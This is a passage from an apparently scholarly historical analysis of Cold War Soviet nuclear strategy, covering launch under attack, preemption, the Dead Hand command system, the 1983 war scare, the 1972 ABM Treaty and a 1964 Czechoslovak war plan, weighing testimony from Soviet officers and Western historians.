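| At radar confirmation, 14 minutes before impact | 16 minutes 13 seconds too late | 2 minutes 47 seconds to spare |

Korobushin considered this more than enough time. That assumed the leaders would be awake, together and able to decide quickly, and Mozzhorin had doubted all three. Waiting for radar confirmation protected the leaders against a false alarm but took away most of their time to think.

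According to Danilevich, the General Staff now kept three options open: preemption, launch under attack and retaliation. It preferred launch under attack. The targets depended on the option. A preemptive strike would target missile silos, airfields, command centres and naval bases. Many American silos would be empty by the time of a retaliatory strike, so Tsygichko expected that strike to hit airfields, communications, transport and fuel supplies. Danilevich said more bluntly that crews would retarget the missiles against "cities". Soviet plans thus included both the counterforce attack that American theorists considered dangerous and the attack on society that they considered a deterrent.

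Korobushin said that the leaders might have had some concept of deterrence, but that the military based its calculations on launch under attack. Yet he also said that Soviet planners thought destroying 40 to 45 per cent of the American economy would be "unacceptable damage", and that they believed the Americans had set the figure for the Soviet Union at 30 to 40 per cent. This is essentially McNamara's "assured destruction". The Yalta council may not have decided how much retaliation was enough, but by Korobushin's account somebody later worked out a number. There is no sign that this number limited the size of the force.

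In the Voroshilov lectures of 1973–75, lecturers at the General Staff's academy left open preemption on the battlefield and in a regional war but apparently ruled it out for strikes between the superpowers' homelands. They taught that the warning system should alert the high command within three to four minutes, so that Soviet missiles could be launched before the American ones landed. Danilevich, however, said that strategic preemption remained an option until about 1980.

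The lecturers may have been teaching official policy while a smaller group wrote the plans. Their list of targets also matches Danilevich's for a preemptive strike. It includes missile silos, which make most sense as targets if the missiles are expected to still be in them. The lectures are good evidence that launch under attack had become the approved policy by 1973, but they do not show that the planners had discarded preemption.

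### Preemption after 1980

Burr and Savranskaya report that Brezhnev renounced preemption in 1980. Danilevich gave a consistent account, attributing the change to the size of the arsenals and a better understanding of what a nuclear war would do. The remaining options were launch under attack and retaliation.

Surikov told Hines and colleagues in 1993 that the basic Soviet posture was preemption, because the people who really knew the missiles and control systems did not think they could ride out an attack. He called launch under attack a much less attractive fallback, since it let the Americans launch their arsenal too. He said that by the late 1980s submarine missiles had become accurate enough to join a preemptive strike. He also said that the United States had the same strategy for the same reason, and that Hines was either ignorant of his own country's posture or lying if he denied it.

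Korobushin insisted that the Soviet side did not intend to strike first. He argued that the country would not have spent billions of rubles on such fast communications unless it was preparing to launch under attack. This is not a strong argument, because fast communications are just as useful for preemption. His other evidence is better. He said that in a conventional invasion, crews had standing orders to blow up missiles and silos in danger of capture rather than fire the missiles.

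A request from Ustinov suggests that the question of striking first was not quite closed. In the early 1980s, as defence minister, he asked Dvorkin's institute to study an attack on the American silo fields by missiles on depressed trajectories, which are low, flat paths that give the enemy less warning. The institute's objection was technical. It found that the angle of approach would ruin the missiles' accuracy and reliability, and advised against planning such a strike. Dvorkin presented the study as an exception, since Soviet modelling otherwise assumed that the United States would strike first. Ustinov may not have intended to carry out such an attack, but reducing warning time matters mainly to someone considering a surprise.

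Surikov designed and analysed missile systems and did not write war plans, so his testimony is better evidence of why officers distrusted retaliation than of what the General Staff had decided. Most likely, the political leaders gave up preemption as a policy, but some officers kept it in mind for a crisis. Keeping that option open took little extra preparation, because missiles that could launch within a minute of a warning could launch just as quickly without one.

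### Whether the orders would arrive

Missiles that survive an attack can be used to retaliate only if their crews can receive the order to fire. Kalashnikov complained that the Soviet Union never built a command system that was both sophisticated and able to survive. Only one military cable connected Moscow with the Far East. Using data from several research institutes, he calculated that after a full-scale attack the country could launch 2 per cent of its missiles. The Rocket Forces' own institute put the figure at 10 per cent.

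These estimates give 28 and 140 missiles when applied to the roughly 1,400 Soviet ICBMs of the late 1970s. Podvig thinks that about 300 would have survived in their silos. The figures come from different models, but the gap suggests how many missiles might have survived intact without receiving a launch order.

Even 28 missiles with six warheads each would have carried 168 warheads. Many Western theorists would have considered that plenty to deter an American president, who could not be sure the number would be so low. Soviet officers, however, seem to have seen a force that would almost entirely fail at its job, and they also doubted that the political leaders would react to a warning in time. Kalashnikov sent the General Staff a very critical report, which led to some modernisation, but in 1993 he still thought the improvements insufficient.

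The General Staff tightened its control in the early 1970s to prevent anyone from firing without permission. Danilevich said it then worked to ensure that authorised orders got through, sending commands automatically by telephone, radio and other channels at once. The next step was the command missile, which carried a radio transmitter. Engineers put these missiles in hidden silos near the ICBM fields and protected them against pressures of 3,400 psi. Once in near space, each would broadcast launch orders to its own group of ICBMs. Kataev said that design work began in the mid-1960s and the missiles were operational by the mid-to-late 1970s. The Americans had a similar system.

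### Dead Hand

Someone still had to fire the command missiles. Soviet engineers therefore worked on an automatic trigger known as Dead Hand (*Mertvaia Ruka*). Western writers also call the whole system Perimetr. The trigger was meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the Soviet leaders before they could give an order. As Kataev described it, the leaders would unblock the system in an extreme crisis, expecting to be dead by the time it acted. Sensors near the command missiles would then monitor for the light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions. If the sensors registered an attack, the system would launch the command missiles, and the ICBMs would follow with no living person involved.

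When Hines asked whether an earthquake might set off the system, Korobushin replied that "the system is not on" and that its operators would activate it only in a crisis. The witnesses disagreed about whether a working system existed.

| Witness | Connection with the system | Account of the automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | In charge of the Rocket Forces' control systems | In place in 1992, but switched off |
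| Kataev | Central Committee's defence industry department | Operational by the late 1970s and still deployed |
| Surikov | Said that he and his subordinates designed it | Akhromeev rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and it "was never realized" |
| Danilevich | Adviser on doctrine in the General Staff | Halted because it was too dangerous and unreliable |

Korobushin gave his account in Kataev's office with Kataev taking part, so their accounts are not independent. He was also answering a question about an American directive on targeting the Soviet leadership, which he said would have been "futile". Making that point gave him a reason to describe the system as finished. Surikov had no obvious motive to claim that his own design had been rejected by Marshal Akhromeev. Hines dated the rejection to after September 1984, when Akhromeev became chief of the General Staff. If that is correct, the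 trigger cannot have been operational in the 1970s.

Burr and Savranskaya note that two Western specialists, Steven Zaloga and Bruce Blair, believe the system did enter service with its automatic feature. The command missiles very probably existed, but the interviews alone cannot settle whether the trigger was automatic. The disagreement would be easier to understand if the Soviet Union had deployed a version that kept a person somewhere in the launch process, because one officer might loosely call such a system automatic and another might not.

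Deterrence theory does not easily explain the secrecy, since it holds that a threat works only if the enemy knows about it. The system makes more sense as reassurance for the Soviet side. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow his death has less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. Valerii Yarynich, who helped to develop Perimetr, told *Wired* magazine in 2009 that this was its purpose. This purpose would also fit the officers' constant worry about having to decide too fast.

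### Green and Long on the fear of American weapons

American strategists generally took the Soviet ability to retaliate for granted. In *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that Soviet leaders did not, because they feared that American counterforce weapons might eventually take it away. Long restates part of the argument in *Red Glare* (2018). The arms agreements of the 1970s limited the number of weapons but not their quality. The United States made its missiles more accurate and improved its ability to find submarines and mobile missiles, and by the early 1980s Soviet leaders were increasingly afraid that it could neutralise their deterrent.

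Long cites Soviet calculations for the mid-1990s, by which time the Americans would have finished modernising their forces. After an American first strike, Soviet retaliation might hit only 100 targets in the United States. A modest missile defence could halve that number, and a very effective one could cut it to fewer than ten.

A hundred nuclear explosions in the United States would still have been a catastrophe, and according to Western theory the prospect should have deterred any president. If the hypothetical defence is left out, these calculations describe mutual vulnerability with a smaller margin. They are much better evidence that Soviet planners doubted this vulnerability would last, and Milne considers expecting it to last the most important part of believing in it. The calculations also help to explain the interest in preemption, launch under attack and command missiles, which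 make sense for a government that distrusts its own ability to retaliate.

Long also quotes Iurii Andropov, then head of the KGB, as saying in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one, and that it wanted superiority to "check" the Soviet Union and then declare "checkmate" without fighting. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020), gives more of the conversation, which was with Erich Mielke, the head of the East German secret police (the Stasi). Andropov added that the Americans were not building factories and palaces in order to destroy them.

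Long uses the remark as evidence of fear, and Miles uses it as evidence that Andropov did not expect an attack. Both readings seem right. Andropov feared that an American advantage would let Washington dictate terms in peacetime. This supports Green's view that counterforce could have political effects even while both countries remained vulnerable. But this is only one conversation, and a KGB chief talking to an allied secret policeman had good reason to emphasise the threat.

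### The war scare of 1983

Two years later, by some accounts, Soviet leaders came close to believing that the attack was coming. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board. In October the United States invaded Grenada. American Pershing II missiles were about to arrive in West Germany, and Kataev thought they must be aimed at the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles. Then, from 7 to 11 November, NATO staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an annual exercise, Able Archer 83.

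Gordievsky, who later defected from the KGB, was then working in London for both the KGB and the British. He later said that KGB headquarters had sent its foreign stations an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November, which he took as a sign that Moscow feared the exercise was cover for a nuclear first strike. He linked this fear to RYaN, a Soviet-led intelligence effort to detect preparations for a nuclear missile attack. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 found that Soviet leaders had seen no real danger of imminent war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board disagreed, concluding that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

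Miles found in the archives of the Warsaw Pact countries that RYaN could hardly have raised the alarm, because it was still a research project. The KGB wanted computers to sift large amounts of data for signs of war, such as full car parks at government offices, blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. Officials did not settle on the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. About a month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the central decisions had not yet been taken. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, considered the project a waste of time.

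This refutes the idea that RYaN persuaded the leadership to prepare for war. It is weaker evidence about what the leaders feared, since somebody had thought a surprise attack likely enough to start the project. The KGB had also sent some of its foreign stations a preliminary list of warning signs in February 1983, so officers could report alarming rumours even without a computer.

Miles's evidence on Able Archer itself is stronger. East German officers knew the script in advance and wrote that the exercise's nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence gave the exercise barely a page. General Batenin told Hines that the Soviet side listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release circuits and believed it would recognise a real order. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting after the airliner was lost, but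 at its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic business. Andropov, by then general secretary, was ill and away from the Kremlin, but his bodyguards recalled no urgent visits to his bedside.

Those who see real danger rely more on what Soviet forces did. The National Security Archive (2018) cites an officer who commanded nuclear weapons and said his unit and others went on "combat alert". By his account, the chief of the General Staff and the head of the Rocket Forces constantly monitored the exercise. Western intelligence also reported that Soviet units had moved nuclear weapons to the forces that would deliver them and had grounded most flights. The Archive concedes there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch.

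Miles replies that the alerts were limited and that officers at the missile bases attributed them to the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November, when they thought an attack more likely. He also points out that the Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, just as the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons. A government that suspected a trick would have done the reverse. But intelligence that the American government released in 2021, after his article appeared, suggests that the commander of a Soviet air army in Eastern Europe had ordered his units to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

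Senior officials' denials are less conclusive than they look. Akhromeev said he could not remember Able Archer, but he named two larger exercises from the same autumn as the most dangerous, so he may have known the events by another name. He did not think war was imminent, though he did think the United States might start one. Kataev told Hines and colleagues that his department in the Central Committee had regarded the early 1980s as "a pre-wartime period" and arranged night shifts to keep someone always on duty. The East German files are also biased. The historian Vojtech Mastny, himself sceptical of the war scare, notes that the Stasi shredded many papers in 1989 but kept those that made its agents look competent or peaceable.

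Miles is persuasive on the narrower question of whether Soviet leaders took Able Archer for a real attack or considered preempting one. There is no good evidence that they did. His argument does not rule out an accident among the units on alert, whose commanders may have been more nervous than the Politburo. It also does not weaken the evidence that Soviet officers believed the United States was capable of a first strike. Korobushin said he had firmly believed until the mid-1980s that the United States was also willing to launch one.

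Launch under attack faced its sharpest test on 26 September 1983, when the satellite warning system reported a mass launch of American ICBMs. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, immediately judged it a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his decision. Miles argues that the General Staff would have challenged him if it had lived in constant fear of a surprise attack. But according to Korobushin, the command did not treat an attack as confirmed until radar had detected the missiles, so the General Staff may only have been following procedure.

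## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972

On 26 May 1972 Brezhnev and President Nixon signed a treaty in Moscow on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, the interceptors, launchers and radars that a country uses to destroy incoming nuclear missiles. Each government promised not to defend its whole territory with them. No other Soviet decision of the Brezhnev years came as close to Western deterrence theory, according to which such defences are dangerous and each side should leave the other able to retaliate.

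Scholars disagree about what the Soviet signature meant. Milne cites Emanuel Adler's view that both governments negotiated because they had accepted their vulnerability as permanent. She also cites Matthew Evangelista, who thinks the Soviets did not realise this until Gorbachev's time. If Evangelista is right, Moscow gave up nationwide missile defence at least thirteen years before it accepted the American theorists' reason for doing so.

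### What the treaty limited

The treaty allowed each country two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 the two governments cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept the one around Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and shut the site down in 1976.

The treaty also banned ABM systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, and banned giving air-defence missiles the ability to stop strategic missiles. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, because a large radar further inland could help guide interceptors. The treaty had no end date, but either government could leave on six months' notice if it decided its supreme interests were in danger.

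On the same day, Brezhnev and Nixon signed a second agreement that froze the number of missile launchers for five years and left the Soviet Union with more launchers than the United States. Washington had insisted on settling the two agreements together, so the limits on defences were part of a larger deal.

A hundred interceptors could matter even between countries with thousands of warheads, because Soviet specialists had estimated that their country could launch only 2 to 10 per cent of its missiles after an American attack. The table applies these figures to 1,400 Soviet ICBMs, assuming that the United States has a nationwide defence of 100 interceptors and that each destroys one warhead.

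| Retaliating force | Warheads launched | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet ICBMs with one warhead each, 2 per cent launched | 28 | 0 |
| The same, 10 per cent launched | 140 | 40 |
| Soviet ICBMs with six warheads each, 2 per cent launched | 168 | 68 |
| The same, 10 per cent launched | 840 | 740 |
| American ICBMs that survive the Soviet attack Podvig modelled for 1983 | about 950 | about 850 |

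The table shows how unequal the stakes could look from Moscow, although real interceptors would have missed often, submarines are left out, and the Soviet estimates may date from after 1972. Soviet ICBMs did not yet carry several independently aimed warheads in 1972, so the first two rows are closest to the situation when Brezhnev signed. On the most pessimistic estimate, even a small American defence could have stopped all retaliation by Soviet land-based missiles, while a Soviet defence of the same size would hardly have reduced American retaliation. A Soviet officer could therefore have wanted the treaty even if he cared nothing for strategic stability.

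### Kosygin in London and at Glassboro

Five years earlier, Moscow had argued for missile defences on principle. In February 1967 Prime Minister Kosygin visited London, where Prime Minister Harold Wilson and Foreign Secretary George Brown asked him to consider a mutual halt. A British diplomat later showed the record to an American official, who copied out parts of it. These notes survive in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967). The deputy under secretary who forwarded them to the White House called them "the best and deepest insight we have had" into Soviet thinking on the subject.

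Kosygin said scornfully that President Johnson and McNamara seemed to be asking why anyone should build defences when offensive weapons cost less, and he called this "obscurantism and misanthropy". Any child knew offensive weapons were cheaper, he said, but what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way"? He argued that a country that built defences and did not develop its offensive weapons was plainly concerned with defending itself, and that if governments scrapped their defensive plans, they would spend the money on more offensive missiles.

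He nevertheless said he "fully understood" the American argument that when one side built defences, the other would increase and improve its offensive weapons. But he thought mankind could live in peace if every country could perfect its defences, because they would neutralise nuclear war. He thought the best outcome would be to renounce nuclear weapons altogether.

This is unusually good evidence about a Soviet political leader because it shows Kosygin stating one of the theory's central claims and then rejecting the conclusion. He knew the theory but did not welcome mutual vulnerability, at least as a permanent arrangement. He may have been posturing, and general disarmament was a standard Soviet proposal. But he reportedly forbade any discussion of preemption, so his preference for defences seems to reflect moral distaste for keeping the peace by leaving everyone's cities exposed, rather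 than a plan to win a nuclear war.

He also told the British that Moscow had not made a final decision, and that he did not want to develop ABM systems because they were very costly. The later policy change was therefore smaller than his language suggests.

Johnson tried again in June, when he met Kosygin at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey. He brought McNamara to make the case over lunch. National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused" by McNamara's explanation of why defences were destabilising. Kosygin sounds more indignant in Read's digest (*Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*), which was probably written in early 1968. He said the trouble in the world came much less from defences than from offensive weapons, which both sides had developed beyond reason. He was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had compared the costs of offence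 and defence, and accused the Americans of taking a commercial approach.

McNamara replied that he wanted to limit both kinds of weapon. Two days later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin was still complaining that the Americans wanted to discuss "defensive systems only" and said he could not agree to that. Johnson asked more than once when and where McNamara could meet Soviet experts. Kosygin offered to bring a delegation himself if Johnson really wanted to discuss disarmament, but he saw little chance of progress while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

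The Soviet ambassador, Anatolii Dobrynin, gave the Americans another explanation in August 1967. In a record held by the National Security Archive, he said that diplomats found it hard to argue this issue because opponents of an agreement could make technical claims that diplomats could not dispute. The American note-taker understood these opponents to be the Soviet military. Dobrynin also thought that the large audience at Glassboro had inhibited McNamara, and that Johnson should have let him speak to Kosygin in private. If Dobrynin was being frank, the Soviet leadership had not yet decided, and Kosygin's firmness concealed a disagreement at home.

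### From refusal to proposal

According to the State Department, Soviet leaders put off arms talks for the next year by linking them to Vietnam and the Middle East. Warsaw Pact troops then invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, on the eve of an announcement that formal talks would begin. The talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, four months after the Defence Council met near Yalta and approved the aim of being able to retaliate.

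In December 1970 the Soviet delegation proposed a separate agreement on ABM systems, although Kosygin had previously refused to discuss defences alone. Washington rejected the proposal because it wanted limits on Soviet offensive missiles too.

The balance between the two countries' programmes had also changed. In London Kosygin had said that the United States was doing less work on missile defence than the Soviet Union. By the end of 1970 the Americans were building a system with two types of nuclear-armed interceptor. The larger could reach missiles in space several hundred miles from its launch site, so a few bases could cover a wide area. The smaller had a range of about 25 miles and would attack whatever got through. Moscow therefore had more to gain from a ban than it had in 1967. The timing makes it hard to tell whether Soviet leaders had accepted the American argument or had only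 begun to fear American interceptors.

### Garthoff's case

Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the American side of the talks, made the fullest case that Soviet leaders had accepted mutual deterrence. He set it out in *Mutual Deterrence and Strategic Arms Limitation in Soviet Policy* (1978) and defended it for many years. In a later work, which Hines quotes, he wrote that from 1963 to 1987 deterrence was "a crucial element of Soviet State and military policy".

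Part of his evidence came from *Military Thought*, the General Staff's restricted journal. In 1969 Major General V. I. Zemskov wrote there that a nuclear balance existed, and that one side could upset it by building a highly effective missile defence while the other lagged behind. This was the American argument against ABM systems, and Zemskov did not expect Americans to read it. He wrote before the talks began, so he was not repeating a negotiating position. But he warned only about a change in favour of the imperialist countries, and did not say that a Soviet lead in defences would be dangerous.

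Garthoff also drew on the Soviet negotiators' statement at the opening of the Helsinki talks that mutual deterrence existed. They said that a country hit by a first strike could still deliver a crushing blow, so starting a nuclear war would amount to suicide. This reasoning resembles the RAND analysts' conclusion of 1952 and differs sharply from the belief in victory that Team B later attributed to Moscow.

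His third argument rested on the treaty. A government that expected to fight and win a nuclear war would want to protect its cities from any weapons its first strike missed. Soviet leaders instead agreed to forgo nationwide missile defence indefinitely, which left the country open to retaliation. When the Soviet legislature considered the treaty in 1972, even Defence Minister Grechko said it would prevent a chain reaction between offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin had acknowledged the same chain reaction in London.

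Hines places Garthoff among the majority of American specialists, who thought Moscow relied on counterforce weapons to deter an attack and would fight in the hope of winning if deterrence failed. Garthoff did not claim that the Soviet armed forces had accepted McNamara's theory of deterrence, but he believed that the political leaders had given up the aim of superiority. The testimony Hines collected from Tsygichko, Danilevich and Kalashnikov contradicts this.

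### Hines's reply

Hines disagrees with Garthoff's claim that Moscow thought mutual deterrence was stable. He reports that Soviet strategists considered the balance unstable because new technology and growing arsenals could put one side ahead. That fear is compatible with the treaty, since a limit on American defences removed one way the Soviet Union could fall behind. The epigraph to Hines's thesis quotes both Garthoff and another American analyst, John Dziak, who considered Soviet deterrence the business of diplomats, disinformers and propagandists. Hines does not go as far as Dziak. He thinks Soviet leaders applied the logic of deterrence but rejected the idea that mutual vulnerability was desirable, and so tried to limit the damage they would suffer.

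Garthoff's evidence is weakest where it rests on what the Soviet negotiators said. They wanted an agreement with Americans who believed in mutual deterrence, so they had reason to say that Moscow believed in it too. Dobrynin's 1967 remarks show that some diplomats favoured a deal that others in Moscow opposed, so an American who talked mostly to diplomats would have heard too much from the deal's supporters.

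But the Soviet delegation included General Nikolai Ogarkov, then a deputy chief of the General Staff and later its chief, and the weapons scientist Aleksandr Shchukin. *The Big Five* (1995), by Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolai Detinov, who both worked on Soviet arms negotiations, also makes it hard to dismiss the treaty as the Foreign Ministry's project. It describes a Politburo commission, chaired by Ustinov, that supervised the talks from 1969. The commission's members included the foreign minister, Grechko, the heads of the KGB and the Military-Industrial Commission, and, at first, Keldysh.

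They had to agree on a position before the delegation could present it, so Grechko's ministry must have been involved. But his consent is weak evidence of what he believed, because he had also signed the Yalta decision in 1969 and then delayed the hardened silos and mobile missiles that were supposed to follow from it.

Zemskov's article and the treaty are firmer evidence than the negotiators' statements, because the article appeared in a restricted journal and the treaty was an act of government. Hines's chronology of Soviet nuclear strategy from 1965 to 1985 includes silo hardening, command missiles and the quarrel between Ustinov and Ogarkov, but omits the ABM Treaty. Hines says the Soviet Union rejected mutual vulnerability and was trying to limit damage, so he needs to explain why it gave up the most direct means of doing so. One possible explanation depends on how well Soviet leaders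 thought missile defence would work.

### Weak defences, an American lead and Keldysh's advice

When Brezhnev signed the treaty, the Soviet system around Moscow had about 64 launchers. The Americans had begun to put missiles with around ten independently aimed warheads on their submarines, and each submarine carried 16 missiles. Seven of those missiles could deliver about 70 warheads, more than the Moscow system could stop even if every interceptor hit. A nationwide system would have needed thousands of interceptors, and the Americans could have answered it with more warheads.

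Washington was also better placed to win a race in defences. It had the advantage in the electronics that radars and guidance depend on, and Soviet officers tended to assume that any American programme would eventually work. A treaty that stopped both sides therefore suited Moscow, which expected to fall behind. Moscow could have signed for this reason without believing that America's ability to retaliate benefited anyone.

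The third consideration was money. Kosygin twice told the British that ABM systems were expensive. Keldysh, who had argued at Yalta against a large missile defence, also advised against the expense.

Expense alone is a poor explanation, because Soviet leaders were not thrifty about weapons. They bought two competing ICBMs to avoid a quarrel and let missiles pile up in warehouses to keep factories busy. Missile defence also had the support of its own designers and factories. The cost probably counted against it because the defences would have worked so poorly, and this reasoning is close to deterrence theory. If Keldysh thought the money would be wasted because the Americans could always add more warheads, he believed that defences could not end mutual vulnerability. McNamara had shocked Kosygin with much the same comparison of costs.

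Some of the practical explanations are therefore compatible with Garthoff's. A Soviet leader who signed because he believed no missile defence could ever work had accepted an important part of what Garthoff says he accepted. He had accepted much less if he believed only that defences could not work yet, and he might then have continued to develop them. The text of the treaty does not show which of these beliefs led to the signature.

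American motives were no purer. In May 1972, US officials pointed out that the country could leave the treaty if its retaliatory forces came under threat. They thought the United States would lose nothing by signing, since it would gain time to develop a better defence for its missile silos. They also valued protection for command posts and radars because it would let a president consider responses short of all-out nuclear war. Soviet officials may have made similar calculations.

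### Moscow's interceptors and the air defences

Many Western observers thought Soviet conduct after 1972 showed that the treaty meant little. In 1980 The Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View* judged that the Soviet military had never accepted the need for mutual vulnerability or the idea that defence could conflict with deterrence. American analysts who believed that Moscow was preparing to fight a nuclear war cited its improvements in missile defence and its civil defence programme as evidence.

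The system around Moscow is the weakest part of this case. The treaty allowed this system, and its successor around Moscow still had no more than 100 interceptors. It might have stopped an accidental launch or a few missiles from a smaller nuclear power, but it could not have saved the capital from a serious American attack. In London, Kosygin had said that China was cutting wages and housing to build nuclear weapons, and that this did not suit the Soviet Union at all. The Soviet government could have wanted protection from China while accepting that it had none from the United States.

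Soviet air defences fit Garthoff's argument less well. The treaty did not limit defences against bombers, and the Soviet Union kept thousands of anti-aircraft missile launchers and a separate branch of the armed forces to run them. The United States dismantled most of its own air defences in these years because there was little point in stopping bombers while missiles could get through, but this reasoning evidently did not persuade Soviet planners.

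The Soviets had other uses for air defence, though. Akhromeev told Hines that American bases around the Soviet Union and constant reconnaissance flights along its borders caused great tension in the General Staff. Habit and rank mattered too. General Batenin said that Ogarkov, as chief of the General Staff, wanted to abolish air defence as a separate service and divide it between the air force and the army, and that this was a major issue in his quarrel with Ustinov. Ogarkov thought the country was paying for more protection than it could use and, according to General Gareev, proposed spending less on air defences deep inside the country, but he lost his post soon afterwards.

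The best evidence that some planners had not given up on missile defence is *Strategy of Deep Operations*, the General Staff's top-secret manual of 1977–86. Batenin told Hines that its account of a future war began with an "anti-space operation" against incoming missiles, followed by an operation against bombers. Soviet officers were therefore still planning to shoot down American missiles years after their government had promised not to build a nationwide defence against them. The operation may have involved only the interceptors the treaty permitted around Moscow, and military planners write plans for any weapon they have, however little they expect from it.

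Moscow also broke the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the border it faced. Blank (1991), in *SDI and Defensive Doctrine*, notes that the Soviet government admitted the violation and was still modernising its air and missile defences at the end of the Cold War. According to later Russian accounts, the government chose the site because building further north, where the treaty would have allowed a radar, would have cost more. That is plausible, since the government had also accepted less survivable silos to save money. It also suggests that Soviet officials did not think complying with the treaty was worth a large construction bill.

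### How much Moscow had accepted

The treaty is strong evidence that Moscow acted on deterrence theory in missile defence. The Soviet Union never built the nationwide system it had renounced. It was much less consistent in other areas, buying more accurate missiles and, by Danilevich's account, keeping preemption as an option until about 1980. Harold Brown, the former defence secretary, told Hines that Soviet leaders accepted mutual deterrence but never stopped trying to limit the damage of a war. Brown was too generous about parity, but on this point his description fits the record better than Garthoff's or Team B's.

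The treaty also supports the view that Soviet leaders believed they were vulnerable and did not expect missile defence to change that soon. It is less certain whether they thought this would last. Some people in Moscow, probably including Keldysh, seem to have thought that the attacker would keep the advantage. Others may have been waiting for better radars. Kosygin's conversation in London is better evidence than the treaty that Soviet leaders knew the theory, because a government can sign a document without sharing the other side's reasons for it.

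Almost no evidence shows that Moscow welcomed mutual vulnerability. Soviet leaders had good reason to want American defences limited, and in return they gave up a Soviet system that they did not expect to work. Proof that they welcomed the result would require a Soviet official who opposed an *effective* Soviet defence because it would frighten the Americans. Zemskov did not say this, and Kosygin said nearly the opposite when he imagined a peaceful world in which every country had perfect defences. The idea persisted into the late 1980s, when the two governments were arguing about defences in space and some prominent Soviet figures suggested that Moscow might prefer thin nationwide defences on both sides to the treaty.

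In 1970, Ustinov's commission recommended a separate ABM agreement to the Politburo. Its paper, together with any written advice from Keldysh and the Defence Ministry's objections, is the evidence most likely to settle the question. If the commission argued that Soviet interceptors would not work before the 1980s, then Moscow was postponing the competition in missile defence. If it argued that more American warheads would defeat any defence the country could ever build, then Garthoff was right about what Moscow believed. Only a passage saying that the Soviet Union was safer because the United States could retaliate would show that the commission also welcomed mutual vulnerability.

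## Plans for war in Europe and limited nuclear use

The ABM Treaty left American and Soviet cities vulnerable to missile attack, which made it harder for Washington to promise to protect Western Europe. In its exercises, NATO routinely assumed that the larger conventional forces of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would drive it back to the Rhine within days and that it would then have to use nuclear weapons first. But a full-scale attack on the Soviet Union would lead to the destruction of American cities in return, and Soviet leaders might doubt that any president would order one to defend Western Europe.

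Western theorists of limited war thought a threat to use a few nuclear weapons would be easier to believe than a threat of all-out nuclear war. In their scenario, NATO would fire a few at military targets and pause. Soviet forces might answer with about the same number, and the two sides would then bargain, each knowing that the other could do far worse. Such controlled escalation would work only if Soviet leaders recognised a small strike as a message and replied in kind.

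Moscow officially ruled out limited nuclear use. Its stated policy was "all against any", meaning that it would answer any use of nuclear weapons with a full nuclear attack on the homeland of whoever had started it. Many American analysts believed this. Others suspected that the Soviets only wanted to convince Washington that it would gain nothing from a limited war. One analyst, Notra Trulock, thought Soviet leaders must have prepared selective strikes, because otherwise they would have to choose between all-out war and stopping short of victory.

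### The Czechoslovak plan of 1964

In February 2000 the historian Petr Luňák found a war plan dated 11 October 1964 in a military archive in Prague. Luňák explains in *Planning for Nuclear War* that it was the first plan from the confrontation between NATO and the Warsaw Pact to emerge from either side's archives. It set out the tasks of the Czechoslovak Front, a group of armies that would fight in southern Germany. The troops were to defeat West German, American and French forces there, cross the Rhine, reach Besançon in eastern France on the seventh or eighth day, and then advance towards Lyon.

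Václav Vitanovský, the Czechoslovak chief of operations, recalled that his staff wrote the plan from Soviet directives and took it back to Moscow, where Soviet officers approved it or changed it on the spot. The Wilson Center's *Secret Plan for Nuclear War in Europe* attributes the plan to the Soviet General Staff. Either way, the plan is good evidence of what Moscow wanted in 1964.

The planners expected NATO to open the war with surprise nuclear strikes on Czechoslovakia's main cities, troops and airfields. The Czechoslovak Front would use up to 131 nuclear weapons, but only with permission from the Warsaw Pact's supreme commander, a Soviet marshal.

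| Stage | Missiles | Bombs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four days | 44 | 26 | 70, of which 41 in the first strike |
| Advance to Besançon, by day seven or eight | 42 | 7 | 49 |
| Reserve | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Whole operation | 96 | 35 | 131 |

The front was to hold back 90 weapons from its first strike to use later, not for bargaining. The planners wanted to use most of them against NATO reinforcements and any nuclear launchers they had not yet found. The plan contains no pause and no non-nuclear version of the war.

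Bohumír Lomský, the defence minister who signed it, knew what Western strategists were proposing. He said they wanted to limit the use of nuclear weapons only until the best moment came for a massive strike. "We reject these false speculative theories", he said, and he promised to answer any nuclear use with a massive offensive against all the enemy's targets. He also said the alliance did not intend to use nuclear weapons first and had to prepare for a war that began without them.

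In the summer of 1964 the Warsaw Pact held a large joint exercise with a non-nuclear opening phase. But Luňák finds that in exercises over the following years, planners still expected nuclear weapons to be used by the third day at the latest. In his view, the Czechoslovak and probably the Soviet military recognised only one threshold, the one between conventional and nuclear war. The Western theory depended on several further thresholds within nuclear war.

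### East German exercises and the Polish map

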